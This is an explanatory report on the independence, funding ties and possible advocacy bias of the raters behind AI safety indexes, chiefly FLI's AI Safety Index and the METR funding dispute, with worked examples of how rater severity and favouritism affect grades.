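# Rater independence, funding and perceived advocacy bias in AI safety indexes

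## What is an AI safety index, and what would make its rater independent?

An AI safety index is a published comparison that scores or grades AI companies on their safety practices. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An index covers both how a company's models behave and what the company does as an organization, such as whether it tests for dangerous capabilities before a release and whether it protects employees who report problems. The grades have no legal force, but they can affect a company's reputation because journalists, investors, legislators and prospective employees read them, so the rater's own standing matters.

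Critics say the graders formed their views on AI risk before looking at any company, take money from people with stakes in the companies or their competitors, and pick their experts from one community. To weigh these complaints, it helps to know how they arrive at a grade and what "independent" could mean for a grader.

### The main raters

The organization that publishes an index is its rater, and the people who assign the grades are its reviewers, though sometimes the same people do both.

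The best-known index is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and also campaigns on AI. FLI published the first edition in November 2024 and the fourth, called Summer 2026, in July 2026. FLI lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that covered the third edition, and the news agency AFP covered the fourth in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

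SaferAI is a nonprofit based in France, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). It scores only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models.

AI Lab Watch is the website of one man, Zach Stein-Perlman. In his 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he called it "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people".

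Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project with authors at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It is related to the other three, but it measures how much companies disclose about their models (training data, computing power, risks and use), not whether the disclosures are reassuring.

### How a company gets its FLI grade

OpenAI's overall grade in the Summer 2026 edition illustrates the procedure that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes. FLI first chose 37 indicators, the single items on which it assesses a company, such as whether the company has published its whistleblowing policy. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military use of their systems. It sorted the indicators into six domains, each of which receives one grade: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks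 (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10).

FLI then picked nine companies based on their models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, on April 11, 2026, whether they were still investing in frontier systems, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia should each have at least one company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at that point, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its continued research.

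FLI's staff then gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026. They read the technical reports that companies publish with their models, policy documents, research papers, safety test results and news stories, and they emailed each company a 35-question survey. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it; the other four companies did not. Some of the material came from other raters. FLI used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, and it used AI Lab Watch's tracking for technical safety research. Agreement among these raters about a company is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked from separate sources.

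The evidence went to seven outside reviewers, most of them academics in AI safety or governance. Reviewers give each company a letter grade for a whole domain, and FLI deliberately sets no weights for the indicators within it. One reviewer might treat OpenAI's whistleblowing policy as the most important part of Governance and Accountability, while another might care mostly about its corporate structure. They grade against an absolute standard, so in principle every company could get an A, or none. They can add a short justification. FLI assigns domains by expertise, so not all reviewers grade every domain.

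FLI converts each letter grade to a number on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. If *n* reviewers grade a domain, each reviewer's grade has a weight of 1/*n* in that domain's score and 1/(6*n*) in the overall score. A domain with four indicators counts as much toward the overall score as a domain with ten.

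OpenAI came out at 2.28. The full results were these:

| Company | Score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

In a small slip, FLI lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its results table and a C+ in the text beside it. The C is probably correct, because the other eight companies' grades all fit a rule that a score must reach a grade's value to earn that grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is only 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

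Other raters use discretion at different points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains how SaferAI's staff score 12 companies on 65 criteria, using weights they set themselves. For each of the 780 scores, they publish the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The companies' scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), two team members separately scored each of 13 companies on 100 indicators. They agreed 89.4% of the time and discussed the rest, and each company could then contest its scores. It is fairly clear whether a company has disclosed the size of its training data, but FLI's reviewers also have to grade whether its plan for controlling a future superhuman system is credible, which is a matter of judgment.

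Stein-Perlman is more candid about his numbers than the other raters. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he did not "feel great" about them and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any substitute he knew of.

### Four senses of independence

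Calling a rater independent may mean that it takes no money from the companies it rates. Financial dependence is the oldest worry about ratings of any kind, and it is most acute under issuer-pays, where the rated party pays the rater. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) address this worry in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal for outside audits of AI companies. They point out that banning fees tied to the verdict is not enough, because an auditor may still suspect that next year's contract depends on this year's findings.

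Calling a rater independent may also mean that it takes no money from the rivals of the company it grades. A rater could refuse all money from that company and still rely on a donor who holds shares in a competitor and gains when the company looks bad. An index raises this problem more than an audit does, because it grades competitors side by side. In an index of nine companies, a donor with a stake in one has a reason to want that company graded well and little reason to object to low grades for the other eight.

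Raters can also have personal or professional ties to the companies they score without any money changing hands, and two of the four raters have disclosed such ties. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, one of the 12 companies it then scored. G42 came third, at 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues mention the connection in footnotes to both the list of companies and the ranking. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues report that the scores were final before he started, that he had no part in the project afterwards, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

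The hardest sense to pin down is independence from a prior view, meaning what a reviewer believed about AI risk before seeing the evidence on a company. By its author's account, AI Lab Watch had no funder, employer or affiliation, which would make it independent of financial and institutional ties. Yet the site rests on his list of what AI companies ought to do, and someone who thinks catastrophic risk from AI is far-fetched would have drawn up a different list. SaferAI is also open about its starting point. Its statement of aims, reprinted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, cites prominent researchers who think AI could contribute to the downfall of societies, and adds that nobody yet knows how to manage the risks properly.

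A conflict-of-interest rule normally deals with money and ties. A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or professional tie that could sway a judgment, whether or not it does, and the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues borrow from finance and other industries follow that definition closely:

- no direct financial stake in the company under audit, at least for the lead auditor;
- no heavy dependence on a single client (other fields often draw the line at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees);
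- a wall between auditing a company and advising it;
- a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction;
- public registers of affiliations and financial stakes.

Such rules deal well with the rated company's money, reasonably well with ties, and only partly with rivals' money. A ban on stakes in the companies under assessment covers a shareholder in a competitor only if the index also grades that competitor. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free of political influence, but that concerns outside pressure, and nothing on the list addresses the views an auditor already holds.

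The Future of Life Institute chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but lists as a limitation that their backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". In its survey, it also asks AI companies about the financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence of the outsiders who test their models.

There are decent reasons to leave opinions out of conflict-of-interest rules. A reviewer can sell shares or sit out a waiting period after leaving a job, but can't do the equivalent with a belief. The belief may also be correct, or at least the product of long study. Anyone able to judge whether a plan for controlling advanced AI is credible has probably thought about the subject long enough to have a view, so a panel chosen for having no views would consist of people who had never studied it. Still, because the rules omit opinions, a rater can comply with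 all of them without resolving the critics' first complaint.

### Severity and favouritism

A reviewer's views or ties can affect the grades in two ways, which people who study job appraisals have long distinguished. Severity is a reviewer's tendency to grade every company lower than other reviewers would. Dartmouth's *Common Rater Errors*, a guide to appraising staff, calls this strictness, the habit of placing everybody at the low end of the scale. Favouritism is grading a particular company higher or lower than the same evidence would earn another company.

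In a hypothetical example, two reviewers, Ines and Tom, grade two companies, Alder and Birch. The evidence supports a B (3.0) for Alder and a B- (2.7) for Birch. Ines always gives the grades the evidence supports, while Tom's grades vary.

| What Tom does | Alder's average | Birch's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades to the evidence | 3.0 | 2.7 | Alder |
| Marks both companies one full letter lower | 2.5 | 2.2 | Alder |
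| Gives Alder its B, and Birch an A- | 3.0 | 3.2 | Birch |

In the second row, Tom is severe, so both averages drop by half a point and Alder still leads by 0.3. In the third row, he favours Birch, and Birch moves ahead even though he has treated Alder fairly.

The result for severity has an exception at the bottom of the scale, because an F can't be lowered. For example, a company with a D in each of two domains averages 1.0, and a company with an F and a C- averages 0.85. If a reviewer lowers every grade by a full letter, the first company gets two Fs and averages 0, while the second gets an F and a D- and averages 0.35, which puts the weaker company ahead. Even an evenly harsh reviewer can therefore change the order slightly among companies with many failing grades.

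A financial tie or friendship connects a rater to a particular company, so it would mostly produce favouritism, either for that company or against its competitors. A prior view can bias the ratings of all companies or only some. A rater who thinks no company should be building such systems yet has a reason to mark all of them down, while a rater who likes executives who talk about the danger has a reason to mark some of them up.

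The difference between severity and favouritism matters because an index makes two kinds of claim. AFP's July story opened with both, reporting that the industry as a whole falls short and that Anthropic scored highest. Severe reviewers would undermine the first claim but not the second. Favouritism could produce the wrong winner even if the general picture was about right.

How much one reviewer could affect the ranking depends on the size of the gaps between companies. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points. To produce that gap alone, one of the seven reviewers, grading every domain, would have to shift Anthropic relative to OpenAI by about 2.7 points in each domain, the distance from an F to a B-. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, a gap that one reviewer could produce by changing one domain grade by one step.

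Both errors are hard to recognize from outside. A reviewer who looks severe may simply hold companies to a higher standard, and more lenient reviewers are not necessarily right. High marks in every area are also ambiguous. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes "true halo", where someone is good at everything, from the error of letting one good impression influence all the other ratings. Anthropic's lead in five of FLI's six domains could reflect either. Telling them apart would require knowing whether another company with the same evidence would have received the same grades.

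### Actual and perceived bias

Severity and favouritism are both forms of actual bias because they concern the relation between the grades and the evidence. Perceived bias is readers' belief that a rater is biased, and it can exist even when the grades are fair. SaferAI's work for G42 is enough to make a reader wonder about G42's third place, whatever the merits of the score. Actual bias can also go unnoticed. A reviewer who strongly dislikes one company but has no shares or awkward friendships would raise no suspicion, and averaging the reviewers' grades would hide the effect of that dislike.

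Disagreement between raters is often weak evidence of bias, though it commonly raises suspicion. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and FLI also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only the written commitments in a company's framework, while the other two raters also count things like published safety research. Meta's framework was more explicit about how harm might occur and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases that let the company decide later. Readers can check the passages and reasoning behind each score.

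Outsiders can check only part of the FLI index's grading. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and excerpts from the reviewers' comments, but it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Confidentiality may well help reviewers be candid about powerful companies, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a low average reflects broad agreement among the seven reviewers or very harsh grades from one or two of them.

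## Who pays the raters, and do their donors have stakes in the companies graded?

Outsiders can't examine FLI's grading closely, so many critics have looked at who funds the raters instead. A common complaint is that people who invested in Anthropic, the top scorer in FLI's index, also fund the groups that judge AI companies. Few critics accuse AI companies of paying the raters outright.

Checking such a complaint requires, for each donor, a record of a gift to the rater and a record of a stake in a graded company. Even together, these records don't show the donor's motives.

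### FLI's budget and donors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its *Finances* page that Elon Musk provided the seed funding for the world's first academic grant program in AI safety, shortly after FLI was founded in 2014. His $10 million gift was announced in January 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI that December and started xAI in 2023. OpenAI has nonetheless suspected him of funding its nonprofit critics.

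Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave far more. FLI calls him its largest donor by far, and says that his 2021 gift was unconditional and that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Politico reported in 2024 that the gift was worth $665.8 million, but FLI gives no figure on its finance page. The reported number is probably the tokens' value when FLI received them. They were mostly Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency whose price swung wildly that spring. Selling a holding that large pushes the price down, so FLI could have received much less in cash.

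The Future of Life Institute (FLI) treats part of Buterin's gift as an endowment and has recently funded itself mostly from savings. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its audited accounts, and about $17 million (unaudited) in 2024, and did only limited fundraising in both years. An earlier version of its *Finances* page listed 2024 income from individual and new donors as $85,000, about half a percent of that year's spending. FLI therefore has almost no current donors to please, and Buterin can't withdraw what he has already given.

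FLI spent $26.7 million, more than half of its 2025 spending, on grants to other charities. It spent $5.8 million on media and outreach and $5.0 million on staff. It doesn't list the cost of the index separately.

FLI also refuses donations from Big Tech, governments and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). The current rule names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI, while the earlier version named no company. The rule applies to companies and doesn't mention their shareholders or employees, so FLI could accept a donation from someone whose fortune is mostly Anthropic shares.

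### The other three raters

The smaller raters' known ties to graded companies come more from employment than from donations. Stein-Perlman says he had no funder when he launched AI Lab Watch. University researchers produce the Stanford index, and the tie they disclosed was Klyman's move to Google.

SaferAI's work on G42's safety framework deserves more attention than it has had. If G42 paid for the help, SaferAI received money directly from a company it later scored, whereas a foundation that owns shares in a graded company is at least one step removed from that company. Such a payment would be closer to the issuer-pays model than any of the links to Anthropic that critics have complained about.

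### Jaan Tallinn's two roles

The best-documented link between a rater and Anthropic is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. FLI confirms that he has sat on its board since its founding and has donated to it. Anthropic named him as the lead investor when it announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. This establishes that he invested, but not how many shares he holds now. If he still holds any, he has a conflict of interest in the sense used here, because he helps govern an organization that publishes grades of a company he partly owns.

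The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used to write that donors did not influence its positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". Its current, more careful text describes his donations as past ones and presents him as an ordinary member of a five-person board, bound by the conflict-of-interest rules that cover all its directors. It then adds, "No other donor past or present influences FLI's positions."

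The two versions differ less than they seem to. The word "other" still makes Tallinn the exception, and FLI has only explained that his influence comes from his seat on the board. A less noticeable edit, to how FLI describes setting policy, may matter more. FLI used to say that its board and staff decided its policy positions together, and it now says that staff develop them while the board makes sure they fit the mission. Either directors are now further from everyday decisions, or the new wording more accurately describes what always happened.

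Neither version mentions that Tallinn invested in Anthropic. The omission is awkward on the current page, where FLI lists Anthropic among the companies whose money it refuses and discusses Tallinn's role a few lines later. FLI also doesn't say there whether he steps aside when the board discusses the index.

Tallinn doesn't grade anyone, but as a director he could influence the results indirectly through the budget, senior appointments or advice on what the index should measure. No public document shows that he has done so. As an investor in Anthropic, he gains when the company looks safer than its competitors, but FLI also campaigns for limits on advanced AI that could cost Anthropic a great deal of money.

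### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, donate through their foundation, Good Ventures. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, recommends most of the foundation's grants.

The largest claims about the foundation's stake come from Kevin Bass, a commentator on X. Bass (2026) wrote that Moskovitz had moved Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, that it was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. The fifteenfold rise in Bass's own figures is plausible, since investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and by September 2026 SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) was calling it a trillion-dollar business.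 But Anthropic's growth doesn't confirm the $500 million starting point or show that the foundation kept all its shares.

Moskovitz can no longer get richer from shares he has given to the foundation, which removes the most obvious motive for wanting Anthropic to look good. But the foundation's ability to make grants now rises and falls with Anthropic's value, and so does the income its grantees can hope for. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026) expects defenders of the system to point to such transfers. He answers that the structure matters more than any one donor's intentions.

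Good Ventures has little leverage over FLI's index. Open Philanthropy gave FLI about $1.2 million in 2015, for the same research program that Musk had funded, but Anthropic didn't exist until 2021, and FLI has relied on its endowment since then. The fiercest argument over Good Ventures has been about METR, which doesn't publish an index.

### The dispute over METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and assesses whether their developers could lose control of them. It doesn't rank companies, but critics make many of the same complaints about it as about the index raters, and there is much more public evidence for judging the complaints about METR.

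The argument started in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators employee-level access. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bass replied on September 14 that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. He reasoned that Good Ventures was the main funder of a network of AI safety groups, including METR, and that all of them depended on Anthropic's survival.

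Gyges, in an essay published two days after Bass's post, answered the question in its title with a flat no. Crozier (2026) repeated the complaint in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reporting that allies of Anthropic back organizations that warn about AI's harms. Curi (2026), in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the top companies.

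Taken literally, the payroll claim is wrong. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. It admitted in the same appeal that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

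METR's public rules now compare with FLI's as follows:

| Source of money | FLI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Refuses | Refuses cash, accepts free use of models |
| Employees of frontier developers | No rule stated | Refuses |
| Governments | Refuses | Accepts |
| Investors in AI companies | No rule stated | No rule stated |

METR benefits from free use of AI companies' models. The companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text, but METR gets what it calls "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. SE Gyges argues that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, so accepting millions of dollars' worth of them isn't financial independence. This is a fair point about the tokens METR uses for its own research and engineering. It is weaker for the tokens METR uses to test a company's models, because testing requires running them, and paying full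 price would mean giving donors' money to the company being tested.

#### Following the grants

Gyges traces Good Ventures' money to METR in two ways. First, Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR split off from. Gyges concedes that METR seems to have mostly cut that tie.

The other goes through RAND, a large American research organization. It involves Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the steps are these:

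1. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, of which about $17 million was for METR. The Audacious Project raises money for large charitable projects from a group of donors and is part of TED, the conference organization. RAND's *Canary* page also names it as the project's main supporter.
2. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for its work on Canary, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.
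3. Gyges says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded, and suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR.

The first two steps are documented, but the third is partly a guess. The grant record names RAND as the recipient and doesn't mention METR, and RAND had its own share of Canary to pay for. Gyges calls such an understanding probable but admits being unable to prove it.

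METR takes money from people and institutions that have had a financial interest in Anthropic. Its list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's 2021 round; grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money; and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. But the list is long and also includes the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and a British government institute. Bass's claim that METR can't afford to let Anthropic fail depends on how much of METR's budget comes from Anthropic's investors, and nobody can work that out because METR doesn't list the amounts.

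#### Friends, spouses and job offers

Some of the ties involve no money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes this disclosure and praises METR's candor, but argues that the disclosure understates the problem, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside. Gyges also cites Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

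OpenAI has similar links to METR, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator was married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to judging their models. That explains why the ties exist, but it does little to reassure someone who thinks such people will go easy on their friends.

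METR's conflict policy sets a demanding test for such cases. In a passage Bak-Coleman quotes, METR asks staff to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". The passage concerns staff who work on an assessment, but Bak-Coleman also applies it to funders, asking how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspect oil companies. His comparison is a stronger criticism of METR's image than of its findings, because people can perceive bias even in a fair assessment.

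Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, an independence standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. METR fills in the AEF-1 checklist when it publishes an assessment. One question on the checklist is whether anyone on the team works for the company, or for a direct competitor, at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman found from METR's own disclosures that one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of Anthropic, and the correct answer on the form was still "No". The form has no question about job offers, recent jobs or past consulting, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous four years.

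Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 also lets an evaluator's donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. The standard requires disclosure when a competitor of the assessed company holds a stake in the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, a startup that Anthropic invested in in April 2025 and that OpenAI announced as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its shares, it owns part of a firm that is assessing its closest competitor.

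In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced METR's new access in October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's critics and defenders could both accept those criteria, but they disagree about whether a grant from a foundation with large holdings of Anthropic shares counts as financial dependence on Anthropic.

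### Can donors sway a group without asking for anything?

Many critics think donors can influence a grantee's work without giving it instructions. If staff at a group that depends on grants believe that a harsh report on Anthropic would annoy the people who decide on its next grant, they may tone the report down or study something else. Nobody in this dispute has produced an email in which a donor tells a grantee to go easy on Anthropic.

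The amounts at stake make the worry reasonable. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and at a trillion-dollar valuation that would make them some of the largest donors AI safety has ever had. A group could therefore hold back criticism in the hope of future donations, and a list of its past donors wouldn't reveal this.

Funding can also bias a field even when no grantee fears losing it. Suppose a foundation receives proposals from 20 groups, some friendly to Anthropic and some hostile, and funds the 10 that its staff find most sensible. If the staff share Anthropic's general outlook, they will probably find the friendly proposals more sensible. Five years later, the friendly groups have grown and some of the hostile ones have closed. No donor has changed any surviving group's work, so rules against donor interference would not have prevented this.

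There is little direct evidence that groups fear losing funding. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that some groups had declined to sign a public criticism of Anthropic because they were afraid of losing funding. He did not name them, which is understandable because doing so could have led to the loss they feared. As a result, nobody can ask the groups for their reasons or check who funds them. Some may have declined because they disagreed with the text. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. He is in a position to know, but his claim will remain little more than testimony unless at least one group confirms it.

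The best evidence that dependence can soften a report without any instruction comes from METR and concerns access to companies, not grants. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with these companies and that this had affected the project. It let any company drop out without public notice and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, although some had held such a right in earlier arrangements.

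METR needed the companies' cooperation and acted accordingly, so nobody had to threaten it. People who fear losing a grant might well do the same. However, a nonprofit with many donors can survive the loss of one, whereas a single AI company can deny an evaluator access on its own.

METR still depends on companies for access. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and had secured the right to say that material had been redacted, so readers at least know that much of the evidence is missing.

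METR has also criticized Anthropic in public, which would be unlikely if it were the captive evaluator Bass describes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR might still have written a harsher review if it had different donors and didn't need Anthropic's cooperation, but nobody can test that.

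FLI has an endowment, so it has little reason to worry about its next grant. It works largely from public documents and grades companies that ignore its survey, so a company can't prevent a bad grade by withdrawing its cooperation. FLI can also compare companies openly, which METR avoided doing to protect its relationships. Tallinn's seat on FLI's board is a more serious concern for its index than fear of losing grants.

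That fear may matter more among the groups that FLI supports. FLI gave other charities $26.7 million in grants in 2025, more than one and a half times the $17 million that METR received from the Audacious Project. If nonprofits hesitate to criticize a company because its investors might fund them, some may hesitate to criticize FLI's index for the same reason. The groups FLI supports employ many of the people best qualified to find the index's faults.

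## Does FLI's campaigning shape what its index measures?

FLI has little reason to worry about donors, but it campaigns for causes of its own. Its opinions could affect the grades even if no reviewer shares them, because FLI decides what its index counts as safety before the reviewers see any evidence.

### What FLI has campaigned for

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its next major appeal, a statement released on October 22, 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and until the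 public strongly supported it. FLI asked its newsletter readers to sign and share the statement. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that it called for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

FLI took two more positions in 2026. In March it joined trade unions, religious groups and the campaign group Pause AI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. In September its policy director, responding to a joint statement by heads of state, called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to improve themselves or build their successors (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*).

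On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using safety as a brand while weakening its safety pledges. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, signed it. The coalition extended beyond FLI. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also lists Beff Jezos, the online name of a leading advocate of faster AI development, who presumably has little sympathy for FLI's other campaigns.

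But FLI went beyond the two signatures. In its announcement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" that endanger the public, and Aguirre says Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement. Four months earlier, FLI's index had ranked Anthropic first out of nine companies.

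### Choices that come before the grading

FLI is open about the biggest of these choices, which was to make Existential Safety one of the six domains even though, by its own account, leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. The domains count equally, so Existential Safety makes up a sixth (17%) of every company's overall score. The best grade in the domain was a D+ (FLI's text gives C-, but its table shows nothing above D+), which pulls down the leaders' averages. A privacy organization would have built a different index from the same companies. In FLI's index, user privacy is one of nine indicators within Current Harms, so it makes up just under 2% of the overall score if a reviewer weights those nine equally.

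The definitions of the indicators also contain assumptions. For the indicator on existential safety strategy, FLI tells reviewers that the companies aim to develop artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and that many expect to succeed within two to five years. But elsewhere in the grading sheets, FLI quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, saying that he doesn't believe in artificial general intelligence and calling its pursuit a "pseudo-religious endeavor". Mistral got an F in the existential safety domain. That grade is reasonable if Mensch is wrong about where the technology is heading, but if he is right, the indicator penalizes his company for having no plan to control something it isn't building. Reviewers can't judge whether the grade is fair without their own view of the future of AI.

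The indicator on technical safety research involves a similar choice. FLI counts papers that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks and leaves out papers on hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. It finds 46 papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and none from Mistral. Someone who worries mainly about chatbots giving wrong medical advice would want the hallucination papers counted.

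FLI's staff also select and summarize the evidence. Most of what they gave reviewers is quotations, links and dates, but they sometimes added a verdict. In the entry on Anthropic's strategy, they wrote that the company "has arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". The reviewers had this entry in June, and it sounds much like what Tegmark said in November. It can't have hurt Anthropic much, since the company still tied with OpenAI for the highest letter grade in the domain.

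FLI's staff described Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, more fairly in the index's grading sheets than its campaigners did later. The staff told reviewers that Anthropic raised concerns, helped to shape the final version, and eventually gave it cautious support through its chief executive. In its November announcement, FLI wrote that Anthropic refused to back the bill until lawmakers had stripped out key provisions. Both accounts can be true, but a reviewer who read only the announcement would probably give Anthropic a lower grade.

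### What it takes to get an A

FLI gives reviewers a short description of each letter grade in each domain. In Existential Safety, an A requires a "comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards" and research plans for keeping AI systems aligned and under control. A B requires technical pathways "likely to prevent catastrophic risks". An F means "no credible strategy; lacks safeguards or increases catastrophic-risk exposure".

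The evidence sheet has a column for quantitative safety plans, which set numerical limits on the risk that control or alignment fails. FLI found no public plan of this kind at any of the nine companies, so an A was practically out of reach before grading began. That doesn't make the standard wrong, since engineers in other dangerous industries do estimate the probability of disaster, and a company that can't may not deserve an A. But it does guarantee low grades in a domain FLI chose to include, and those grades then support FLI's argument that the industry isn't ready.

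The last part of the F description is more troubling. Many people who want a ban on superintelligence think that building more powerful systems increases the risk of catastrophe, whatever precautions a company takes. A reviewer who thinks so could read the wording as grounds for failing every company in the index. The D+ grades for Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that most reviewers didn't read it that way. FLI could remove the ambiguity by grading only the strategy, just as an F in the Safety Frameworks domain means only that a company has no credible framework.

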